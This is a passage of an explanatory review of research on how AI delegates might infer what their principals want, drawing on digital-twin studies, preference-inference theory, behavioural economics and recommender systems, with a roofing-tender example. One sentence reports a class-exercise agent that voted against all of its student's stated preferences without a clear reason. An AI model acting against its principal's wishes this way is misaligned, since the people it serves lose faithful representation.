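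Some of the variation between people seems to be real. Someone might take a certain sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, which in standard theory should not change anyone's preference. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the match rate for prompts, but only 2.6 points in the match rate for choices. People with no reversals conveyed their preferences about equally well either way. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others had more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still affect their choices.

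Before making the new choices, each person also picked one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% had picked that agent, which is not clearly better than chance. But if luck largely determines which agent does better over 13 questions, nobody could have picked it reliably. People's beliefs about the agents' average performance are better evidence that they misjudge the two methods. Those who picked the prompt-based agent expected it to do better on average, but the choice-based agent did. Those who picked the choice-based agent were right that it did better but overestimated its lead.

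In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) found another mismatch between the help people prefer and the help that works. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that advised them, commented on their plans or acted for them. More people liked the advisor best (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. People with an advisor often changed or ignored its suggestions. The experimenters assigned each player's chip values, so nobody had to put a preference into words.

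Ellis and Huang's three-point gap comes from choices between lotteries, which involve no relationships and give people no reason to be embarrassed about their preferences. It is therefore a poor guide to how much an owner's instruction would miss if the owner favours acquaintances and does not mention it.

### How the writer's skill affects an instruction

An agent's behavior depends on both what the principal wants and how well they write instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra separated these factors by giving every participant the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, one set for buying and one for selling. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents secured a larger share.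 Before submitting their instructions, they saw good and bad examples and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked.

The outcomes still varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers, explained 63%. Better models made little difference. People evidently differ in what Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal.

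Differences in taste cannot explain these results, because everyone was paid for the same thing. Similarly, two owners who want the same contractor could end up with different ones because one of them wrote a clearer brief. A delegate that saw only their instructions could not tell that they wanted the same thing.

### What an hour's interview leaves out

An interviewer can ask about things that a principal would not think to write down. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether this helps predict decisions that are more like the owner's than lotteries are. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions, each about a different area of their psychology, and then three to five follow-up questions. Participants typed their replies, which took about an hour. They then answered 25 dilemmas, short everyday scenes in which values or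 obligations conflict and no answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to the dilemmas.

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person. Predicting whatever most other participants answered had an accuracy of 0.407. The study was small, but large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions to the person did not help either. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was similar with both kinds.

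Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas to see whether GPT-5 had overlooked something in the transcripts. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. In about 7%, GPT-5 had cited a suitable passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the remaining 8%, it had missed the relevant material or failed to combine it. No human checked these labels, but a model from OpenAI reviewed the same errors and found no distinguishing evidence in about 90% of them.

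Claude found distinguishing evidence behind 63% of a sample of correct predictions and 15% of the wrong ones, but it had been shown the right answers, so the difference might only be hindsight. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which they gave Claude the transcript and the question, but not the person's answer or GPT-5's prediction. It found relevant material in 52% of 782 cases, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. Where there was relevant material, predicting the option it favoured would have been right 35% of the time, whereas predicting the most popular answer would have been right 48% of the time.

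The interviews did contain information about personality. When the follow-up answers were included, one of GPT-5's two guesses at a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular personality classification, was right for 54% of people, up from 33% without them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews draw out "traits, not decision policies". An owner might sincerely tell an interviewer that they value both loyalty and thrift, but never say how much more they would pay for a familiar roofer. Even a more capable model could not find that amount in the transcript.

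### A class that trained its own delegates

People might do better if they train the delegate themselves, because they can notice what it still does not know. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a class in which 30 Stanford undergraduates tried this. Before the class, the students said how they would vote on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used as a test. In class, each student talked to an AI agent about how they vote, and the system saved what the student said for the agent to use. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

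On average, the agents matched their students on 62% of the votes. Two students' agents matched all ten. One of these students noticed after about twenty questions that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions that it expected her to find hard. The other answered only a few questions and told his agent to argue with him. A third student gave five long answers, each with rules and exceptions, and a fourth had her agent read the newsletters she subscribed to.

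Hall and colleagues estimate that if the agents were flipping coins, the chance of two perfect scores would be about 1 in 4,600. But the average agent did better than a coin. An agent with a 62% chance of being right on each vote has about a 0.8% chance (0.62¹⁰) of getting all ten right. Among 30 such agents, the chance of at least two perfect scores is roughly 3%. That is low enough to suggest that some agents were better than others, but it is little evidence that the students' methods were the reason. Some students may hold views that are easy for a model to guess, and Hall and colleagues picked out the two methods after seeing the scores.

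Fifty per cent may also be too low a baseline. If most students voted the same way on most proposals, an agent that always gave the popular answer could have beaten 62%. The benchmark was a survey of students who were not shareholders and whose votes had no effect, so the class exercise measured how well agents predicted what students said they would do.

The following week, the agents voted on three of the most divisive proposals and could buy one another's votes with tokens. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Hall and colleagues concluded that an agent that can trade votes needs to know both how its principal would vote and what they would trade away. The owner's delegate would need similar knowledge if its mandate allowed it to bargain.

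### How much of a prediction is about the person

Researchers have run much larger tests with *digital twins*, language models that use data about a real person to answer new questions as that person would. An early study by Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported that twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. The study did not check how well a model would do with much less information, so this figure alone does not show that the twins closely copied each person.

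Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison in 19 new studies with people from the same panel. They scored a twin by how far its answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

Twins given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions did not predict that person's answers significantly better than twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party. The earlier questions had taken each person well over two hours to answer. Predictions were scored by how close they came to the person's answer, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The average score was 0.748 with the earlier answers, 0.746 with the demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers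 scored 0.629.

The results differ somewhat when measured by correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197 with the full data, 0.145 with only demographics and 0.080 with no information about the person. The personal answers therefore helped the twins capture differences between people, but not by much. A delegate needs this ability more than a high average score, because it is supposed to choose as its principal would, even when other people would choose differently.

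Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out where the twins fall short. They split each answer into parts:

Yₚᵢ = mᵢ + aₚ + bₚᵢ + eₚᵢ

Yₚᵢ is person p's answer to question i, and mᵢ is the average answer to that question. aₚ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, bₚᵢ is their particular view on that question, and eₚᵢ is noise, meaning whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part from people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. After they removed the question averages, particular views accounted for about 55% of the remaining variation, general tendencies for 6% and noise for 39%.

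The twins captured about a tenth of people's particular views, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using a language model with data about the individual. In both cases they could test, further training on people's answers made the models worse at capturing particular views. Yet the data allowed better predictions than the twins made. In one dataset, a standard regression that had also learned from other people's answers to the same questions explained about 15% of the variation around the averages, compared with the language model's 5%.

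This is a reason to give the owner's delegate the 20 tenders rather than 500 facts about the owner's life. But the advantage will be smaller than 58% versus 10%, because those earlier answers were to identical questions and no two tenders are the same.

### Personal preferences for AI systems

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of people's answers and also had people judge how well a model served them. They brought back 530 people who had taken part two years earlier in PRISM, the survey of chatbot users that Chen and colleagues analysed. Each participant compared four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which: the standard model, one with extra training on everybody's ratings from the original survey, one with the same kind of training adjusted for each individual, and one with a description of the person in its prompt.

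People liked the first response of the individually adjusted model best in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5%, the standard model's in 22.0%, and that of the model given a description of the person in 17.7%. Random choice would give 25% for each. The difference between the individually adjusted and pooled models was borderline significant, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Adding personal information seemed to make the standard model worse, but much of this was because it then gave shorter answers and people preferred longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the penalty in people's choices was no longer significant.

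Kirk and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each participant, based on their demographics and what they had written about their values and preferences. It reproduced the four models' relative popularity across all participants almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but was much worse at predicting individuals' favourites. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A company could use such a simulation to decide which model to offer everyone, but the owner's delegate needs to predict one person's choices.

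In the experiment, the model a person spoke to first or wrote to most matched their explicit favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. This is a reason to be careful about what counts as part of a record. A log of whom the owner emails most often, for example, is similarly weak evidence of whom the owner would hire.

### Where the results conflict

Studies disagree most about whether interviews help. J. S. Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people, and scored them relative to how well those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these agents scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their attitudes, compared with 0.74 for agents given only demographics. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu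 and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding interview transcripts to demographics generally improved predictions of how consumers respond to advertising. But Su and colleagues found no improvement from interviews.

The most likely explanation is that the agents had to predict different things. Someone who talks about their life for two hours may well mention views on religion or government spending that a survey later covers. In the dilemmas, people had to choose which of two things to sacrifice, and they seldom volunteer that kind of information. Park's agents also did worse on economic games, where people make decisions instead of reporting attitudes, with a score of 0.66. The studies also used different baselines, either predictions from demographics or the most common answer. Peng and colleagues add that Park's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped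 with the test questions. Both Su and colleagues and Deng and colleagues found that an AI interviewer that adapts its questions did not produce more accurate predictions than a fixed set of questions.

An interview can also cover the decision itself, which makes it more like a detailed instruction than a description of the person. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their agents then traded real goods for them. Hall and colleagues write that participants were generally satisfied, but satisfaction doesn't measure how often the agents chose what the participants would have chosen.

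Studies also disagree about whether more data helps. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès in which twins scored 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a written summary of the person helped some models and hurt others, although that test concerned differences between political parties, not individuals. But Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins with rich data tracked individuals' personality answers better than twins with demographics alone. A smaller set of facts chosen for their relevance to personality did nearly as well as all the data. The relevance of the data would explain most of these results, including why Ellis and Huang got a gain from two lottery choices when hundreds of general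 survey answers added so little elsewhere.

The past tenders are the most relevant information for the owner's delegate, especially those in which each bid had an advantage the other lacked. The one experiment that directly compared written instructions with a record of similar choices found that the instructions predicted only slightly less well. The owner's written instruction can also cover a type of job that the firm has never put out to tender. General conversation with the owner has the weakest support. It can reveal attitudes, but an hour of conversation did not help to predict choices in the dilemmas, which are the decisions in these experiments most like choosing between a stranger and an old acquaintance.

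## Finding the cause of a gap between statement and choice

Suppose the known-bidder rule keeps predicting the owner's choices in new tenders, and better quality ratings do not explain why. The delegate has found a gap, but what it should do next depends on the cause, which the list of winners may not reveal. One owner might favour acquaintances because they answer the phone when a roof leaks on a Sunday, which is a sensible criterion that the delegate should learn. Another owner might ring an acquaintance whenever a job is urgent and regret it later, and would not want the delegate to copy the habit.

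### Seven causes and how to test for them

The table lists seven general causes. Several can apply at once, and personal trust or loyalty can act through more than one of them.

| Cause and example | Trace in the record | Test | What the delegate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal cannot put the criterion into words. An editor recognises a good book cover but cannot say what makes it good. | Consistent choices that the stated criteria do not explain | Show new pairs. The editor chooses consistently but cannot give a rule. | Learn from examples and let the principal correct the result |
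| The principal left out a criterion as obvious. A traveller does not mention long layovers. | The principal never takes an option with a certain flaw | Describe an option with the flaw. The principal objects at once and says why. | Add the criterion where the instruction is silent |
| The choices are noisy. A tired manager picks almost at random between similar applicants. | Scattered misses, mostly in close calls | Present the same choice twice | Avoid copying the lapses |
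| The principal has changed their mind. A family that used to fly now wants to take trains. | Old choices conflict with the statement, recent ones fit it | Sort the choices by date | Give recent evidence more weight |
| Temptation or haste wins in the moment. A shopper plans to buy fruit and buys chocolate at the till. | The gap is widest in choices made on the spot | Compare them with choices made in advance | Ask which choice the principal stands by |
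| The principal made the statement to look good or to satisfy a rule. A manager copies the weights from a company template. | The statement changes with the audience, or matches a template | Ask again in private, and look for the rule | Find out whether the rule is binding |
| The preferred option was not available. An office wants recycled paper, but no supplier sold it. | The option is missing from every past menu | Offer it, or ask about it | Keep the criterion, since the record is no evidence against it |

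An unlisted factor may predict an owner's choices because the owner cannot express it or because it seemed too obvious to mention. The files look the same in both cases, but a counterexample can help the delegate tell them apart. If the delegate describes a cheap, well-rated roofer who never answers the phone, an owner who took availability for granted will immediately say that it matters. An owner who has a feel for good contractors may turn the roofer down without being able to explain why. Unlisted considerations are common. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, participants explaining their choices mentioned many factors beyond the information they had received, including side effects and how hard an option would be to carry out.

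Noise is easier to measure. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys in which Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The second survey repeated one pair from the first to see how consistent people were. The delegate could likewise ask the owner to judge a few old tenders again. Suppose the owner picks their usual favourite in any pair 80% of the time. If their two answers about the same pair are independent, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and no rule based on the bids could predict more than 80% of the owner's choices in the long run.

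Random lapses in the principal's choices make every good rule match fewer of them, so they can explain why the stated weights miss some choices. But these misses mostly go the same way, and random lapses would probably have spread them more evenly. The weights were wrong in seven of the eight tenders where they favoured a stranger over an acquaintance, but in only one of the six where they favoured the acquaintance.

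To check for a change of mind, the delegate can look at when the owner chose a stranger over an acquaintance, which happened in two of the 14 tenders. If those were the two most recent, the owner may have begun to change, since a random order would put them there only one time in 91. Choices can also change preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often come to prefer something after they have started doing it. An owner who once had to hire a stranger because nobody else was free might now be glad to do it again.

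Franklin and colleagues also describe preferences about one's own preferences. An owner might still feel drawn to acquaintances but want to stop favouring them. The 50, 30 and 20 would then be how the owner intends to choose, and the old tenders would show the habit the owner is trying to change.

Temptation can reverse a person's choice even when they have not changed their mind. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a person who gives future costs and benefits half the weight of immediate ones. An investment costs this person 4 units and returns 6 units one period later. Well in advance, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the investment is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = 1, and the person plans to make it. When the time comes, the cost counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1, and the person puts it off.

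Checking a stranger's references could be an investment of this kind, since it takes an afternoon now and may lead to a better roof later. The owner could sincerely intend to check them before every tender, but call an acquaintance instead each time. To test this, the delegate could ask the owner to settle the shortlist a month ahead and see whether strangers do better than in the rushed tenders. People face the same conflict between plan and impulse many times a day on online platforms.

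If the owner wrote the weights for someone else's benefit, it matters whose. An owner who wanted to look fair to the staff might give different weights in private. But if the firm's bank requires contracts to go to the highest-scoring bid, the delegate may have to follow the weights even if the owner doesn't much believe in them.

### Why the owner's explanation is not enough

The owner's explanation of why acquaintances keep winning may be unreliable, because people sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but for three of the 15 pairs used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

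Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they later said they had suspected, the total was no more than about a quarter. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only that face had. Johansson and Hall named the effect *choice blindness*.

An owner would probably notice if the files named the wrong roofer, because a contract matters more than a choice between two strangers' photographs. The experiment also does not show that explanations are usually false. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people knew their own criteria better than observers of their choices did. But a made-up explanation can sound as convincing as a true one, so the delegate should treat the owner's reason as a hypothesis. If the owner says acquaintances finish on time, the delegate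 can check whether they do, and whether the owner chooses strangers with an equally good delivery history as often.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal the cause

More data would help with several of these tests, but there is a limit to what any number of choices can show. Suppose the delegate could predict every choice the owner would ever make. It still could not work out from those predictions alone what the owner wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this with a model that splits a person into two unknown parts:

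p(R) = π

R is the *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π.

Take someone who always chooses A over B. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of A | Value of B | How the person chooses |
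|---|---|---|---|
| A competent lover of A | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| A perfectly mistaken lover of B | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| Someone who wants neither | 0 | 0 | Takes A regardless of value |

All three accounts will always predict the same choices, so watching the person for longer cannot separate them. But the difference matters to a delegate, which should supply A to the first person and B to the second. Other explanations are also possible, because for any set of wants, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour. Whatever the delegate does, some reward function would make the result at least half as bad as its worst possible mistake.

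Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by using Occam's razor, choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair of wants and planner. A program that describes a person who wants A and competently chooses it can be turned into one that describes a person who wants B but always chooses A by mistake. This only requires reversing the values and how the planner responds to them, which adds very little code, so the two programs are nearly the same length. The same reversal works for a realistic description of a person with ordinary biases, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish the right wants from their exact opposite.

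The simplest accounts may even be absurd. A program that describes the behaviour and adds "this person wants exactly what they do" is about as short as any that fits. A realistic account also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer. They prove the results about the absurd accounts and the reversed wants for any reasonable programming language.

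The problem also arises in less contrived examples. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he holds the unlikely hand. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite wants, depending on what she believes about Bob's cards.

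The owner's choices are ambiguous in the same way. An owner might hire an acquaintance out of loyalty, knowing that the stranger would do better work, or might care only about good work and overestimate the acquaintance. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, in practice, an observer could learn more about Alice by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. The delegate could similarly show the owner reliable evidence that the stranger's roofs last longer. An owner who cares only about the work should then hire the stranger, while a loyal one may not. This test still assumes that the owner understands the evidence and acts on it sensibly.

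Policy-makers face a similar problem with organ donation, where many people keep whichever option is the default. *Nudging to donate organs* describes two incompatible explanations that both fit the behaviour of people who treat the default as a recommendation. These people may have no settled preference and go along with the advice, or they may truly prefer whatever the policy-maker prefers.

### Which assumptions make inference possible

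In everyday life, people don't worry that someone who wants B might always choose something else by mistake, because they assume that others mostly pursue what they want and go wrong in a few familiar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. A delegate also needs normative assumptions, and its developers can at least write them down.

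Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for a simulated person looking for somewhere to eat. They assumed the person plans sensibly apart from three kinds of failure: false beliefs, random error and a pull towards immediate rewards. The probability of taking an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), where a higher α means fewer random errors. Since better options are always at least as likely as worse ones, this formula rules out a person who loves B but always chooses wrongly. To represent temptation, the model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means a stronger pull towards immediate rewards.

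A computer then works backwards from the observed choices, considering many combinations of wants, beliefs, k and α and giving more weight to those that make the choices likely. In one test, the simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. But the person had taken a longer route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. Someone who prefers the café but expects to give in to temptation would have a reason to do that. The full model therefore gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

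Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% also inferred a preference for the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The result shows that many people find the model's answer plausible, but the person was invented, so there was no real preference to check it against.

The model can also account for unavailable options. When the map included a closed noodle shop, one explanation for the long route was that the person wanted noodles, did not know the shop was closed and settled for the café. Anyone who counted only completed meals would have missed this possibility. The owner's files may contain similar evidence of failed attempts, such as an email inviting a bid from a stranger who turned out to be fully booked.

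*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. The researchers gave language models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with other goals. They estimated each agent's preferences together with its flaws, including short-sighted planning, occasional lapses and a tendency to repeat its last action. Estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently do so. A principal can also repeat a choice out of habit, and in a statistical model with no term for repetition, that habit would appear as a preference. Even a model that predicts well may not have separated preferences from flaws correctly, because different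 combinations of the two can predict the same behaviour.

Under these assumptions, some choices are more informative than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person must trade one kind of mistake against another. It finds that an observer can learn the trade-off more easily when the person is more uncertain about the facts, and can then learn it even if the person decides imperfectly. For the owner, the two mistakes might be hiring a bad stranger and missing a good one. The delegate would learn little about which mistake the owner fears more from tenders with an obviously excellent or hopeless stranger, just as with the easy pairs of lotteries.

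### When economists distrust choices

Economists who advise on pensions or consumer protection have to decide whether people's choices serve their interests. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that they may not:

- **The choice was passive.** At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically.
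- **The choice was complex.** People tend to avoid options they find complicated, and misjudge them when they do choose them.
- **The person had little experience.** Few people get the chance to learn from retiring twice.
- **Someone was marketing an option.** Some investors pay high fees for an index fund when an equivalent one costs far less.
- **The costs and benefits came at different times.** This is the situation in which plans and actions reverse.

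Several of these could apply to the owner. A maintenance contract that renewed automatically is weak evidence that the owner wanted to keep the contractor. An owner who replaces a roof every 20 years has few chances to learn from mistakes, and an acquaintance who takes the owner to lunch may be doing so partly to market their services.

When choices carry a warning sign, Beshears and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence rather than discarding the choices. This evidence includes decisions that people had to make actively, choices by experienced or well-informed people, and what people say they want. Credit card fees show why experience matters. New cardholders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and after paying a fee, a person is about a third less likely to pay it the next month. Most new cardholders were evidently incurring fees by mistake rather than choosing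 to pay extra for the convenience of paying late. For the same reason, a delegate should usually give more weight to the tenders the owner decided after seeing how earlier jobs turned out.

People's statements can be useful evidence of what they want even when they poorly predict what they will do. At one company, two-thirds of employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues argue that such statements should carry some weight, and that people's confidence in a choice can help identify which choices to trust.

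Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid guessing at hidden interests. Under their basic rule, x is better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They distinguish the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear. If the owner chooses the stranger's bid when it is at the top of the pile and the acquaintance's when the order is reversed, the rule ranks neither bid above the other. The rule never overrules a consistent choice, but it can leave many options unranked.

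To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst set aside choices that a person made without properly understanding the options. They call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses under better conditions. In their example, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, which doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit.

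Simply following the majority of a person's choices may be a mistake, since the conditions that help someone decide well may be rare. If an owner spent a week on one tender, with full references for both bidders, that choice could be better evidence of what they want than a dozen tenders they settled in five minutes each.

Bernheim and Rangel also explain how delegation can change what a choice means. If someone prefers a red car to a green one, the colour means the same to them when another person chooses, but anything that depends on who is choosing does not carry over. The delegate can arrange for the acquaintance to do the roof if that is all the owner wants, but if the owner values giving a friend the work personally, an award by software may not provide that.

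### Whether there is a true preference to find

These methods are most useful if the owner has a definite preference that haste, habits and mistakes obscure. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that people may not have one. They argue that economists who try to remove errors from people's choices implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no grounds for believing in this inner agent.

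Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. People who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but it does not show which price is the mistake. Infante and colleagues also imagine a SuperReasoner, who has perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control but is otherwise an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. Better reasoning would not necessarily make the SuperReasoner immune to this, because the cake's position makes it more tempting without causing an error in logic.

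*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* takes a stricter view and treats a reversal in people's rankings between equivalent ways of asking as a clear bias. But even if a reversal proves that something has gone wrong, it does not show which ranking is right. In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sugden (2022) makes this point about the standard theory of rational choice. The theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent, and many different rankings would meet that requirement.

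*the econ within or the econ above* defends the search for error-free preferences. It argues that the search doesn't need an inner rational agent if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than a process of reasoning inside them. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When competing energy suppliers sell an identical product, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made an error, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. By the same standard, an owner who pays an acquaintance more for an identical job has made a mistake if they misread the totals, but may not have if they wanted to deal with someone familiar.

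Sugden describes an alternative that he calls *regularisation*. Someone deciding on other people's behalf constructs a consistent ranking that stays broadly close to their choices, and openly takes responsibility for the judgments needed to make it consistent. The method was meant for public bodies, such as health services that must make decisions from inconsistent survey answers. A delegate could use it by telling the owner, for example, that it has counted the unhurried tenders and ignored the rushed ones. The owner could then accept or reject that judgment.

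Suppose the owner picks acquaintances when the bids carry names and strangers when they do not. If the owner has a settled view about whether names should count, the delegate may uncover it by asking. If not, the owner has to form a view to answer, so the delegate should present the question as a decision the owner still has to make.

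## What recommender systems show about following behaviour

A delegate could treat the owner's habits as the owner's wishes instead of asking questions. Social media, video and music platforms have already tried this policy, on a far larger scale than any experiment on delegates. Their *recommender systems*, the programs that choose what each user sees, infer what people want from what they do and give them more of it. Most predict *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and rank items by the prediction.

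### A user who stays too long

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want more or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away, and the host can't tell which. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a model of online platforms. The model assumes that a platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

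Each user has two decision-making systems. The impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective system decides whether to open the platform at all. It also knows when it has had enough, but it can end the session only when an item fails to catch the impulsive system. Four numbers describe the situation:

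- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive system on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective system still wants content, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the content is worth nothing to the user, but the impulsive system may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

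average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system foresees this and stays off the platform if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish but no better.

| p | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |
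| 0.8 | 14 items | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
| 0.92 | The user stays away | 0 |

If a platform measures session length, its performance appears to improve with each step down to the fourth row. Sessions are longest, at 20 items, when the user's benefit has fallen to zero. A little beyond that point the user quits altogether. Anyone who took the long sessions as a sign of enjoyment would not expect this.

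Engagement and welfare can also rise together. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.95, sessions again average 20 items, but the user now gains 20 from them instead of nothing. The platform cannot tell these two cases apart by session length.

In a mixed case, more moreish content is also more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the benefit climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. If the platform keeps raising p until sessions average 29 or 30 items, the benefit falls to zero. Engagement and welfare rise together as long as users gain more from the extra value of the items they want than they lose from the extra time spent on items they don't.

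The model defines welfare by the reflective system's preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The assumption is easy to accept for potato chips, but harder for an owner who calls an old acquaintance on impulse and, on reflection, is glad to have done so. The model also shows only that engagement and welfare can diverge. Finding out whether they do requires data from a real platform.

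### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

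The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological set (the most recent tweets). The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological set typically vary.

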